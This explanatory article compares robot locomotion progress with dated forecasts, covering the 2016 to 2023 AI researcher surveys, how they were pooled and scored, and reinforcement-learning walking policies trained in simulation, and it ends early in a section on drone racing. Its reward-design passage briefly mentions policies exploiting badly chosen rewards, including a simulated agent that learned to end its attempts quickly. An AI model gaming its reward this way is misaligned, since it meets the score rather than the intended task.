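# Robot capabilities that arrived earlier than forecast: legged locomotion, drone racing and agile motion

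## What researchers forecast for robots, and how to score it

Most of what people want robots to do is either locomotion, which is moving the robot's own body by walking, running, jumping or flying, or manipulation, which is changing the state of other objects by grasping, folding, inserting or assembling them. Forecasts about robots have mostly been too optimistic, especially about manipulation. There are some apparent exceptions in locomotion: four-legged robots that learned to walk in simulation, drones that beat champion pilots, and humanoid robots that outrun people. Judging whether any of these came early requires dated records of what people expected beforehand, and such records are scarce.

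The software that moves a robot is its policy, a function that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. For a walking robot, the inputs might be joint angles and the body's tilt, and the outputs a target angle for each joint. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but many recent policies are neural networks that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The policy acts, a formula scores the result (for example, adding points for forward speed and subtracting them for falling), and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. This takes an enormous number of attempts, and a real robot would break after thousands of falls. Researchers therefore usually train the policy in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot's body would move under gravity, contact and motor forces. No simulator gets the physics exactly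 right, so a policy that works in simulation may fail on the physical robot.

### The 2016 survey

The fullest dated record of what researchers expected is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017). Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, they surveyed researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 (21%) responded. Among other questions, they asked each respondent when AI would be able to do four tasks chosen at random from a list of 32, so the number of forecasts per task is small.

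The respondents were not mainly roboticists. Grace and colleagues describe the highly cited respondents as working mostly in machine learning, with some in statistics, computer science theory and neuroscience, and 82% of all respondents worked in academia. Their field included reinforcement learning but mostly not physical problems such as gearbox wear or a T-shirt slipping out of a gripper. The whole questionnaire took about 12 minutes, so respondents had little time to consider each forecast.

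The respondents were forecasting when tasks would become feasible. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results by AI Impacts, the research project that ran the survey, defines a task as feasible if some lab with top-tier resources could get it working within a year of deciding to try. Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to try. A task can therefore become feasible without anyone doing it, and a public demonstration shows only that the task was feasible by that date.

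The survey had two versions of the timing question. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The others estimated the probability that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both versions give three points on a curve of probability over time, and a consistent forecaster would produce the same curve either way. But AI Impacts found that respondents usually gave later forecasts when they supplied the probabilities, and nobody knows which version produces more accurate answers.

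Grace and colleagues pooled the two groups in two steps. They first fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. This is a flexible curve with two parameters, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, and its cumulative form *F*(*t*) starts at zero and climbs towards one as the years *t* go by. The fit picks the *k* and *θ* that make the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers as small as possible. They then averaged the curves of all *n* respondents, year by year:

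*F̄*(*t*) = (1/*n*) · [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *Fₙ*(*t*)]

The pooled median is the time at which this average curve reaches 50%. It generally differs from the middle respondent's answer. It is also fairly insensitive to extreme answers, because a respondent who expects a task to be achieved in 500 years can lower the average curve by at most 1/*n* at any date.

Three of the 32 tasks required a robot body. One was to "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets" with a bipedal robot. Another was to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The third was to assemble any LEGO set, given the pieces and instructions, using robotics hardware not specialised for the job. Of the three, only the LEGO question came with a note on the state of the art, which in 2016 was a robot that had learned to join single large LEGO pieces.

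| 2016 forecasts | Race | Laundry | LEGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 28 | 30 | 35 |
| Pooled median, both versions | 11.8 years | 5.6 years | 8.4 years |
| As a date | early 2028 | early 2022 | late 2024 |
| Median year for a 10% chance | 5 years | 2 years | 5 years |
| Median year for a 50% chance | 10 years | 5.5 years | 10 years |
| Median year for a 90% chance | 20 years | 10 years | 15 years |
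| Median chance within 10 years | 30% | 55% | 57.5% |
| Median chance within 20 years | 70% | 95% | 85% |

The first three rows of the table come from Grace and colleagues, with dates counted from the end of May 2016, the middle of the survey period. The remaining rows come from AI Impacts, and each gives the plain median for one version of the question. The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse, and people who quote "the 2016 forecast" for the race sometimes mean 2026 and sometimes 2028.

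In the pooled results, respondents expected running to come last, more than three years after LEGO and six after laundry. This ranking is why the survey matters for locomotion. Laundry comes well before the race in both versions of the question, but the gap between LEGO and the race comes mostly from one version. Respondents who supplied probabilities gave the race a median 30% chance within ten years, and LEGO nearly twice that. Those who supplied years put an even chance at ten years for both tasks and gave different dates only at the 90% mark. A straight line between the first group's 10-year and 20-year answers for the race crosses 50% at about 15 years, or 2031. The pooled date of early 2028 falls between that and the second group's 2026.

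It is safe to say that in 2016 machine-learning researchers did not expect a robot to outrun the best humans before one could fold shirts as fast as a shop assistant. On balance, they also expected a LEGO-building robot to come before such a runner.

Forecasts varied widely around each median. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) re-analysed the 2016 answers for the tasks they wanted to ask about again, including laundry and LEGO. Only 14 people had given years for laundry. Their estimates of the time until an even chance of success ranged from 1 to 100 years, with the middle half between 3 and about 9. For LEGO, 13 people gave estimates from 0 to 60 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the chance of a robot succeeding within ten years ranged from 10% to 100% for folding laundry and from 5% to 100% for LEGO. The pooled curves therefore rise slowly. The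 laundry curve goes from 25% at the start of 2018 to 75% in late 2030, and the LEGO curve from 25% in 2019 to 75% in 2034.

The race is also the only locomotion task on the list. Grace and colleagues did not ask about walking over rough ground, racing drones or doing backflips, so any claim that those abilities arrived early is based either on a forecast from another source or on no forecast at all.

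### How the dates moved

Three later surveys put some of the same tasks to similar groups of people.

Zhang and colleagues ran their survey mainly in September and October 2019. They wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 editions of the same two conferences, received 524 responses, and kept 296 for the forecasting analysis. They dropped the race and kept laundry and LEGO, but changed the question. They asked when a task would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be "feasible", because outsiders can check whether something has been achieved publicly. This is a harder standard, so if the 2019 date is earlier than the 2016 date, opinion has certainly moved, but if it is later, the respondents may only have allowed for the time between a task becoming possible and somebody doing it. The LEGO task also became easier in one respect, since the 2019 wording allows specialised robotics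 hardware, which the 2016 wording had ruled out.

When Zhang and colleagues pooled the answers by the 2016 method, the forecast for laundry moved from 2022.1 to 2025.8, a delay slightly longer than the 3.35 years between the surveys. The forecast for LEGO moved from 2024.8 to 2026.8.

Their preferred method gives a different result for LEGO. They took the median of all the shape parameters and the median of all the scale parameters, then drew a single curve from the two, instead of averaging everyone's curves. They cite evidence that this gives more accurate forecasts and resists outliers better. With this method, the LEGO date moves earlier, from 2035.3 to 2028.4, so they list LEGO among the tasks on which researchers had become more optimistic. The laundry date still moves later, from 2024.1 to 2026.2.

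However, the same 35 people's answers from 2016 give a starting LEGO median of 2024.8 by one method and 2035.3 by the other. A robot that first built arbitrary LEGO sets in 2028 would be about three years late by the first and seven years early by the second. The gap probably comes from taking the medians of the gamma distribution's two parameters, shape and scale, separately. For example, three imaginary respondents with shape and scale (1, 6), (4, 4) and (8, 1) would have mean forecasts of 6, 16 and 8 years, since a gamma distribution's mean is shape times scale. The median shape and median scale are both 4, so the combined curve has a mean of 16 years, the same as the most pessimistic respondent's.

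The year-by-year average is the better choice for scoring the 2016 forecasts. It was the method published at the time, and for LEGO its result is close to what each version of the question gives separately (an even chance at ten years, or 57.5% within ten years). Still, a pooled median for one of these tasks is uncertain by some years in either direction. Nobody has published the second calculation for the race, which Zhang and colleagues left out.

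The 2019 answers also show opinion moving in different directions depending on how the question was asked. Among people who gave years, the median time until an even chance of a laundry robot rose from 5.5 years to 10. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance of one within ten years rose from 55% to 80%. Each group had fewer than twenty people, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant change for either laundry or LEGO when they tested the combined data. They also asked five people who had answered the laundry question in 2016 to answer it again. In a little over three years, the pooled date for those five moved from 2021.8 to 2026.8. A shift to later dates is familiar, but five people are too few to establish a trend.

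In summer 2022 Katja Grace repeated the 2016 survey with nearly identical wording and brought back the question about the race. The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander compared the two rounds in his June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*. He used the plain medians from respondents who gave years, so his figures should be compared with the 10, 5.5 and 10 years in the table above, not with the pooled medians.

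| Median date for an even chance | Race | Laundry | LEGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 2016 survey | early 2028 | 2022.1 | 2024.8 |
| Pooled by the same method, 2019 survey | not asked | 2025.8 | 2026.8 |
| One version only, 2016 survey (Alexander) | 2026 | 2021.5 | 2026 |
| One version only, 2022 survey (Alexander) | 2032 | 2027 | 2027 |

Researchers expected the race to be ten years off in 2016 and still ten years off in 2022, so the forecast date had slipped by six years. The date for laundry slipped by five and a half years. The date for LEGO slipped by only one, so that task did come closer. Across all 32 tasks, Alexander found a median slip of three years over the six-year period. His explanation is that many respondents have no model of the task and choose a number that conveys how hard it sounds, about three years for something easy, five to ten for something of medium difficulty,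 and about fifty for something hard. Such a number stays the same regardless of when the question is asked. This fits the race and laundry forecasts almost perfectly, and it means that six years of work on legged robots had no visible effect on how far off machine-learning researchers thought a running robot was.

The last and by far the largest round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It recruited from six publication venues instead of two, and 15% of those contacted took part. It kept the 2016 definition of "feasible" and the 2016 pooling method, and with about 250 estimates for each task, the sampling noise is far smaller than before. The three older robotics tasks (the race, laundry and LEGO) are not on its list of tasks with a pooled median more than ten years away, so their medians all fall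 before late 2033. Compared with 2022, the pooled median moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier.

This round also added a harder physical task, in which a robot must install the electrical wiring in a new home using a one-sentence description and the information a human electrician would have, with no further human help. The pooled median was 17 years, or about 2040. Researchers in 2023 therefore placed a manipulation task furthest off among the physical tasks. This does not quite reverse the 2016 ranking, since wiring a house is a far bigger job than anything on the original list.

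### The first scorings

Patrick Levermore (2023) published the first systematic check of the 2016 forecasts on 1 March 2023 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He judged which of the 32 tasks AI systems had publicly accomplished. He used only the answers from people who had supplied years. Because "feasible" means achievable within a year, he scored the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, although six and a half had passed.

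By his count, AI systems had done 10 of the 32 tasks, while the forecasts implied about 9. He also computed a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. Their score got worse when he stretched or shrank all their dates by a factor of 1.5, and when he shuffled the dates among the tasks.

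On that evidence, the group had done reasonably well overall. Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. None of the three robotics tasks had been achieved. Among people who have checked dated forecasts, Levermore gives the clearest statement of the common view that people overpredict progress in robotics.

The robotics half of that verdict had little evidence behind it. None of the three tasks had been done by early 2023, but only laundry had reached its median date. The respondents had given the race and LEGO a 10% chance within five years, and Levermore scored both at 10% because he rounded down to the nearest probability that they had stated. If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated and the three tasks independent, the chance that none would have happened by then was 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 40%.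 The chance is somewhat higher if progress on one robotics task tends to come with progress on the others. A result that probable cannot show that the forecasters were too optimistic about robots.

Alexander graded the same forecasts three months later and got a similar overall result for 2016. Respondents had predicted six tasks too early, including laundry, and six too late. He left the race and LEGO open because he used 2026 as the date for both. In the 2022 round, nine tasks had happened earlier than respondents predicted and none later. Some of the nine had happened before the survey went out, and none involved a robot.

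Both scorers shortened the task descriptions in misleading ways. Levermore's table describes the race as beating "a human", but the actual question requires a robot on two legs to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets, so beating an amateur on a running track would not count. Alexander's table describes the laundry robot as matching "the best humans", but the question requires it only to match a median shop employee. It must match that employee's speed as well as quality, so folding equally well at a third of the speed would not count.

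### Lead

To compare a capability with its forecast, two numbers are useful. The first is the lead:

lead = median forecast date − arrival date

The lead is positive if the capability came earlier than forecast and negative if it came later. The arrival date is the first public demonstration that meets the wording of the forecast. For forecasts of feasibility, such as those in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, this date understates the lead, because some lab could presumably have done the task a little sooner had it tried. If a task is still undone after its median forecast date, its lead is already negative and falls by a year every year until it is done.

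The second number is the probability that the forecast gave to arrival by that date, or *F̄*(arrival date) in the notation above. It measures how surprised someone who believed the forecast should be. When both numbers come from the same curve, a positive lead always goes with a probability below 50%, but you can't tell from the lead alone whether it was 45% or 2%. For example, a robot that met the survey's laundry standard in October 2030 would have a lead of minus 8.7 years, but the 2016 respondents, taken together, gave a 25% chance to an arrival at least that late. With curves this flat, an arrival most of a decade before or after the median is an ordinary outcome.

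The same caution applies to early arrivals. By 2026 humanoid robots had passed human running records. Suppose that one of them won the survey's race in mid-2026, with all four conditions met. The win would come a little under two years before the pooled 2016 forecast. It would be only mildly surprising, because respondents had put the chance of arrival by then at 30% or 50%, depending on how the survey asked them. But it would come about six years before the 2022 survey's median forecast of 2032. The 2022 forecast would be the worse one, even though respondents had six more years of robotics to look at.

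## 2017 to 2022: walking learned in simulation and moved to real robots

None of the surveys asked about walking, so evidence of what people expected has to come from roboticists' own writing. In 2018 most walking robots ran on controllers that engineers had built by hand. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design as a chain of modules. One module models the robot as a point mass on a weightless leg and calculates where the next foot should land. Another plans the foot's path through the air, and the last drives the joints along that path. Highly trained engineers spent months tuning such a controller and had to repeat much of the work for every new robot or manoeuvre.

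The main alternative was trajectory optimisation, in which a computer searches for the best movement using a fuller physical model of the robot. This automated more of the work, but it needed a lot of computation while the robot was operating and performed worse than the best hand-tuned modules. Progress on rough ground was slow with either approach. In January 2019 Hwangbo and colleagues still named a demonstration from 2010 as the state of the art.

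Reinforcement learning could in principle replace the whole chain with one trained policy, but it had achieved little on real legged robots. Training on the robot itself could take weeks or months. Researchers had trained animated figures to walk and run in simulators, but many moved unnaturally, and Hwangbo and colleagues thought it "highly questionable" whether those policies would work on physical machines. One exception was Minitaur, a small four-legged robot that walked in 2018 using a policy trained in a simulator. Its motors drive its legs directly, so equations can describe them accurately. Larger robots mostly have gears, springs or hydraulics, which are much harder to model.

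*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, February 2018) set out the doubts in detail. Irpan worked on robotics at Google Brain and believed in the method, but its failures exasperated him. It needed a huge amount of practice. One of the best programs took the equivalent of 83 hours of play to reach human level on Atari games that people pick up in minutes. The method was unreliable. When he trained a policy ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, changing only the random numbers, three runs failed. Policies also exploited badly chosen rewards. He pointed out that Boston Dynamics, the company most people associated with walking robots, did not use reinforcement learning.

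Irpan did not say when any of this would change. He saw no reason why the method couldn't work given more time, noted that robotics had made a lot of progress in moving policies out of simulators, and told people who wanted to use it to "ask me again in a few years". He also listed conditions that favour success, including a nearly unlimited supply of experience and a reward that comes quickly and often. Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan had listed.

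### From sensor readings to joint torques

The walking policies of the next few years share a basic design. On ANYmal, the dog-sized robot that Hwangbo and colleagues used, the policy's input, or observation, includes the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's velocity, the angle and speed of each of the 12 joints, the previous action, and a command such as "forward at 0.5 metres per second". A much simpler controller at each joint turns the policy's output, or action, from a target angle into a torque, the twisting force of the motor:

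τ = *K*ₚ(*q\** − *q*) − *K*_d · *q̇*

Here *q* is the joint's angle, *q̇* its speed and *q\** the target angle. The first part acts like a spring pulling the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper slowing it down. On ANYmal, *K*ₚ is 50 newton-metres per radian, so a joint that is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) short of its target gets a torque of 10 newton-metres, minus a little damping. The joint doesn't have to reach its target, so a policy can make a leg push hard against the ground by setting targets that would put the foot below the surface.

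This arrangement lets the network run much more slowly than the joint controllers. In *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, Siekmann, Green and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for Cassie, a two-legged robot, that issued new targets 40 times a second while the joint controllers updated 2,000 times a second. Target angles are also easier to learn with than torques, because an untrained policy that outputs angles close to the standing pose will roughly stand, while one that outputs random torques will mostly fall.

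The reward tells the algorithm what counts as good walking. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a fairly typical one, a weighted sum of nine terms:

| Purpose | Term | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Match the commanded velocity | φ(velocity error) | 1 |
| Match the commanded turning rate | φ(turning error) | 0.5 |
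| Avoid bouncing | −(vertical speed)² | 4 |
| Avoid pitching and rolling | −(pitch and roll rates)² | 0.05 |
| Move the joints gently | −(joint accelerations)² − (joint speeds)² | 0.001 |
| Use little torque | −(joint torques)² | 0.00002 |
| Change the targets smoothly | −(rate of change of targets)² | 0.25 |
| Avoid knocks | −(number of collisions) | 0.001 |
| Take long steps | each foot's time in the air, minus 0.5 seconds | 2 |

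The function φ(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/0.25) equals 1 when there is no error and falls towards 0 as the error grows. If the command is 1 metre per second, a robot moving at 0.75 scores 0.78 on the first term, one moving at 0.5 scores 0.37, and one standing still scores 0.02. Holding a torque of 20 newton-metres on all 12 joints incurs a penalty of 12 × 20² × 0.00002, or about 0.1.

The bound on φ matters because an untrained robot makes large errors. If it lost points in proportion to them, it would lose many at every step, and falling over to end the attempt could be its best option. Irpan had heard of a colleague's simulated agent that learned to end its attempts as quickly as possible. Hwangbo and colleagues chose a similar bounded function to prevent this.

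The penalties create the opposite problem, since a robot that stands still avoids most of them. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalties by a factor that started at 0.3 and rose towards 1. Each update raised the factor to the power 0.997, so it passed 0.9 after about 810 updates. By then the robot has learned to move, and the penalties improve how it moves.

The algorithm tries to maximise the expected total reward, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With the value of 0.99 that Rudin and colleagues used, and 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 60% of an immediate one. During training the policy's actions include some randomness, so the robot tries different movements in similar situations. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward should follow from each situation. After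 a batch of attempts, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than predicted and lowers the probability of those that led to less. The standard version, proximal policy optimisation, limits how far the policy can move in each update, because data collected with the old policy are a poor guide to how a very different one would perform. The new policy then collects fresh data, and the cycle repeats.

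### Crossing from the simulator to the robot

All of this takes place in a simulator, and the hard part was sim-to-real transfer, getting the trained policy to work on a physical robot. With ANYmal, the trouble came from the motors. Standard equations describe the robot's rigid parts well, but each joint combines a motor, gears and a spring with several layers of software, all of which add delays. Hwangbo and colleagues trained one policy with an idealised model of the motors and another with a detailed model that they had tuned by hand for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step on the real robot without falling.

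They then trained a small neural network to imitate the motors. They moved the robot's feet up and down in waves of varying size and speed, pushed the robot about by hand, and recorded what each joint did 400 times a second. Since the 12 joints are identical, less than four minutes of recording gave them over a million samples. The network takes a joint's speed and its distance from the target, measured now, 0.01 seconds ago and 0.02 seconds ago, and predicts the torque the joint will produce. On data from real walking, its average error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for the idealised model.

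To handle the remaining errors, they used domain randomisation, varying the simulator's physical properties during training so that the policy would also cope with the real values. They trained on 30 versions of ANYmal whose parts differed in mass by up to 15% and whose centres of mass and joints shifted by up to 2 centimetres, and they added noise to the velocity readings. For Cassie, Siekmann and colleagues used much wider ranges. They multiplied the masses by 0.5 to 1.7 and the joint friction by 0.5 to 3.5, and varied the policy's rate between 37 and 42 steps a second to imitate delays. The drawback of wide ranges is that a policy that must work on both ice and rubber will move cautiously on each.

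Hwangbo and colleagues' policy worked on the real ANYmal without further training. When they gave the robot random speed commands, its average speed error was 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best existing controller on the same robot. The new policy also used about 30% less torque. A second policy, trained for speed, reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than the robot's previous record. A third got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions tested, including one almost upside down. Training the walking policies took about four hours on an ordinary desktop computer and gave the robot nine days of simulated practice.

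These results came eleven months after Irpan's essay and clearly beat hand-built control on one robot. They were still modest in absolute terms, because ANYmal was walking on a flat laboratory floor and robots built for speed were much faster. MIT's Cheetah had run at over 5 metres per second, and Boston Dynamics' WildCat had reportedly reached 8.5.

### Rough ground, first blind and then with vision

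In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) took ANYmal outdoors without using any cameras. When they used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a policy on simulated rough ground with only the robot's joint and tilt sensors, it did not learn to walk in a reasonable time.

They solved this with teacher-student training. They first trained a teacher policy that received information only a simulator can supply, such as the exact shape of the ground around each foot, the contact forces and the friction. With these extra inputs it learned quickly. They then trained a student policy to imitate the teacher using a recent history of the robot's own sensor readings. The student's training minimises

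*L* = (*ā* − *a*)² + (*l̄* − *l*)²

where *a* is the student's action, *l* is its internal summary of the terrain, and *ā* and *l̄* are the teacher's versions. The second part pushes the student to work out what the ground is like from how the legs have been moving. During this stage the student controls the simulated robot while the teacher supplies the right answer for each situation that comes up. The student therefore also learns what to do after its own mistakes, which the teacher would seldom have made.

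Lee and colleagues also adjusted the difficulty during training, favouring terrain that the current policy could cross between 50% and 90% of the time. The simulated terrain was all rigid, with shapes such as hills and steps, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water. It averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss, compared with 0.20 for a leading hand-built controller, and it crossed vegetation where the hand-built controller repeatedly failed. If a foot caught on a step, the robot lifted it higher on the next swing, although nobody had programmed it to. The policy also controlled two robots through four one-hour missions in an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US military research agency, without any locomotion failures.

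Lee and colleagues showed that a walking policy trained in simulation could work on terrain unlike anything in its simulator. There had been good reason to doubt this, because no simulator could model mud or crumbling ground at the speed reinforcement learning requires. It probably worked because joint measurements give a simplified picture of the world. A foot sinking into mud produces much the same measurements as a foot landing on ground that is lower than expected, which happened often in training. However, a hand-designed generator supplied the basic stepping rhythm, which the network then adjusted, and the robot could only trot.

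In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) did not use the rhythm generator and worked with a much cheaper robot, the 12-kilogram Unitree A1. In simulation, their policy received eight numbers summarising 17 physical quantities, including friction, added weight and the strength of each motor. These quantities are unknown on the real robot, so a second network estimated the eight numbers from the last half-second of movements and commands. If a leg moves less than it should for a given command, for example, the robot may be carrying a load.

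In simulation, a policy trained with domain randomisation alone succeeded in 62.4% of trials. With the estimator it succeeded in 73.5%, and with the true values 76.2%, so the estimator provided about four-fifths of the benefit of perfect information. Estimating all 17 quantities directly was worse than estimating nothing, with 56.5% success, presumably because many combinations of weight, friction and motor strength produce the same joint readings. Outdoors, the robot never failed on sand, mud or tall grass, but it managed the stairs on a hiking trail in only 70% of trials. Indoors, it carried 12 kilograms, its own weight, with a high success rate, though each indoor test had only about five trials. Kumar and colleagues concluded that a truly reliable robot would also need vision.

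Adding vision is hard because depth sensors often give wrong information outdoors. They may return no reading at all on snow, or register tall grass as solid ground and an overhanging branch as a wall. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) dealt with this through teacher-student training. The teacher received a perfect map of the terrain, while the student received a map with noise, errors and gaps, along with the readings from its joints. To imitate the teacher, the student had to learn when to rely on the map and when to rely on the joint readings.

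Miki and colleagues' policy reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres and walked at 1.2 metres per second on flat ground. Lee and colleagues' blind policy started to fail at steps of 20 centimetres and walked half as fast. Miki's team then took ANYmal on a 2.2-kilometre hike on the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland, with 120 metres of climbing over wet rock and tree roots. The robot finished in 78 minutes, close to a hiking planner's estimate of 76 for people, and reached the summit four minutes faster than the time on the official sign. It did not fall, though the team stopped to reattach a shoe and change batteries. The policy followed a commanded speed and direction and did not choose the route.

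### A month of practice in twenty minutes

Training was still slow. Rudin and colleagues reported that Lee and colleagues' policy took 12 hours to train and Miki and colleagues' took 120. One bottleneck was moving data between the computer's main processor, which ran the simulators, and its graphics card, where the neural networks ran best. Rudin and colleagues ran both the simulation and the neural networks on a single graphics card, using an NVIDIA simulator that could handle thousands of robots at once.

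Their main run had 4,096 simulated robots. Each took 24 steps between updates of the policy, there were 1,500 updates, and each step lasted a fiftieth of a second:

- 4,096 robots × 24 steps = 98,304 steps per update
- 98,304 steps × 1,500 updates = about 147 million steps
- 147 million steps ÷ 50 per second = about 2.9 million seconds, or 34 days

The policy learned from 4,096 simulated robots practising at the same time. Each robot practised for just 12 minutes, with 24 time steps in each of 1,500 updates. The run took under 20 minutes, so together the robots gained experience around 2,500 times faster than real time. Hwangbo and colleagues simulated nine days in four hours, about 54 times faster than real time.

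Adding more robots did not always help. With a fixed amount of data per update, more robots meant fewer time steps for each, and the algorithm performed poorly when each robot's share was much shorter than half a second. To keep the task at the right difficulty, Rudin and colleagues used levels, as video games do. A robot that crossed its patch of terrain moved up a level, to higher steps or steeper slopes, and one that covered less than half the expected distance moved down.

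In simulation, the finished policy climbed 20-centimetre stairs almost every time. The real ANYmal also walked up and down stairs, but its map of the terrain was worse than the simulated one, and Rudin and colleagues had to limit the robot to 0.6 metres per second. They were aiming for fast training rather than maximum robustness.

The speed helped indirectly with Irpan's complaints. Reinforcement learning still needed a lot of experience, as 147 million steps is about eight times the number of Atari frames he had found excessive. But simulation now generated experience so quickly that the amount hardly mattered. A researcher who can train a policy in 20 minutes can change something and try again if a run fails or a reward has an unwanted side effect.

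### Two legs

Walking on two legs is harder, because a two-legged robot has to keep balancing even when it stops. Siekmann and colleagues trained Cassie to climb and descend real stairs without cameras. They started with a method already used to train Cassie to walk on flat ground, and their only major change was to add random staircases to the simulator, each with one to eight steps 10 to 21 centimetres high. At first they also added special rewards and inputs for stairs, but they removed these one by one and found that none was necessary.

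In simulation, networks with memory succeeded at climbing stairs far more often than networks that used only current input, presumably because a blind robot has to remember that its foot has just hit something. Training took 300 million time steps, or 87 days of simulated walking. The stair policies used about 20% more energy on flat ground than policies trained without stairs. They also failed more often at low speeds, perhaps because the robot then had too little momentum to carry it past a badly placed foot.

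Placing the feet precisely was harder. *Sim-to-Real Learning of Footstep-Constrained Bipedal Dynamic Walking* (2022) describes a Cassie policy that followed commands for each footstep. On the real robot, large steps came out too short and the robot drifted sideways. In *Learning Dynamic Bipedal Walking Across Stepping Stones* (2022), Duan, Malik and colleagues got Cassie across moderately difficult patterns of stepping stones, using an overhead camera to locate the stones.

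### What is routine in 2026

In 2026 this kind of training no longer takes a large specialist group. Two researchers at the University of Louisville trained a walking policy for a Unitree Go1 in about three hours on one consumer graphics card, again with 4,096 simulated robots (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026, *Isaac Sim-to-Real*). The policy worked on the real robot without further training, followed speed commands about as well as the manufacturer's controller, and kept the robot from falling through three increasingly hard kicks. The same method, with additions, has since produced jumps and acrobatics, but it has worked less well for robot hands.

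Some of the old difficulties remain. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's policies transferred badly until they added a learned motor model like the one from 2019. Designing a reward also still takes a lot of trial and error. Theirs has 19 terms, more than twice as many as Rudin and colleagues', and they added several after earlier policies scraped the robot's legs on the ground or pushed its joints to their limits.

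Policies can also fail when the robot's body changes in ways that training did not cover. *SHOES* (Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka, 2026) describes domain randomisation as a standard recipe for legged robots and reports tests of a Unitree Go2 wearing shoes. In simulation, shoes reduced the robot's speed in the commanded direction to 67% of its barefoot level. A small add-on network, trained for the equivalent of about ten minutes of walking, brought it back to 93.5%. When the real robot was commanded to walk backwards at 0.30 metres per second in shoes, it reached only about 0.10 without the add-on and 0.25 with it.

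Humanoid robots have similar problems. *HumanoidNDM* (2026) studied motion tracking, in which a policy reproduces a recorded movement while keeping the robot balanced. Most such policies go straight from the simulator to the robot without further training, but a 1.5-kilogram weight on a hand or a damaged arm motor can noticeably spoil the movement. *HumanoidNDM* corrected for this by training the policy further on data from the robot itself. In simulated tests with added weight, weaker joint control or slippery ground, this reduced position errors for the robot's parts by 30% and orientation errors by 47%.

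### Whether learned walking came early

Learned walking has no median forecast date, so its lead can't be calculated. Irpan's "few years" comes closest, but it referred to reinforcement learning in general and is far too vague to score. If he meant three to five years, that would be 2021 to 2023, slightly after Lee and colleagues' outdoor results of October 2020. Most of his essay described the state of the field in early 2018, and it was largely correct. His list of favourable conditions even fits walking well, since a simulator provides nearly unlimited experience and a walking robot earns or loses points at every step.

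The doubt about simulators is a better candidate for a failed prediction, because it implied that learned policies would not cope with mud or snow. But it comes from Lee and colleagues, who disproved it. They wrote only that such a hypothesis "could be held", named nobody who had held it, and attached no date to it.

Legged robots could already cross rough ground before 2019. Lee and colleagues judged their robot's stability on loose debris to be comparable to the state of the art, and their large improvement was mainly over earlier published controllers for ANYmal. Their method was new because it took days of work, where building a controller by hand had taken months, and it could be transferred from one robot to another with few changes. A forecast about what robots can do might have missed this advance entirely.

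Learned walking went from a flat laboratory floor to a mountain hike at human pace in three years, after nearly a decade in which the best published result on rough ground had hardly improved. Anyone extrapolating from that decade would have expected much less by 2022, so the progress probably surprised many people. It is impossible to say by how many years, because the only dated forecasts for legged robots from this period are about the 5-kilometre race. The 2022 survey, whose forecast was still ten years, came half a year after Miki and colleagues published the hike.

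## 2019 to 2026: autonomous drones against human racing champions

Unlike with learned walking, somebody forecast a date for success in drone racing, and races against people test that forecast fairly directly. The aircraft are quadcopters, small drones with four propellers, which fly in a fixed order through square gates with openings typically about 1.5 metres wide. A human pilot wears a headset showing live video from the drone's camera and controls the total thrust and how fast the drone rotates about each of its three axes. The propellers all push in the same direction, so the drone has to tilt to turn or brake. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe speeds above 100 kilometres per hour and put an expert pilot's average reaction time at 220 milliseconds. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone flies about six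 metres in that time.

An autonomous drone has to fly the same course using only its onboard sensors and computer. Much of the difficulty is state estimation, working out the drone's position, speed and orientation from sensor data. Fast flight blurs the camera images, and a position error of half a metre can make the drone hit the side of a gate.

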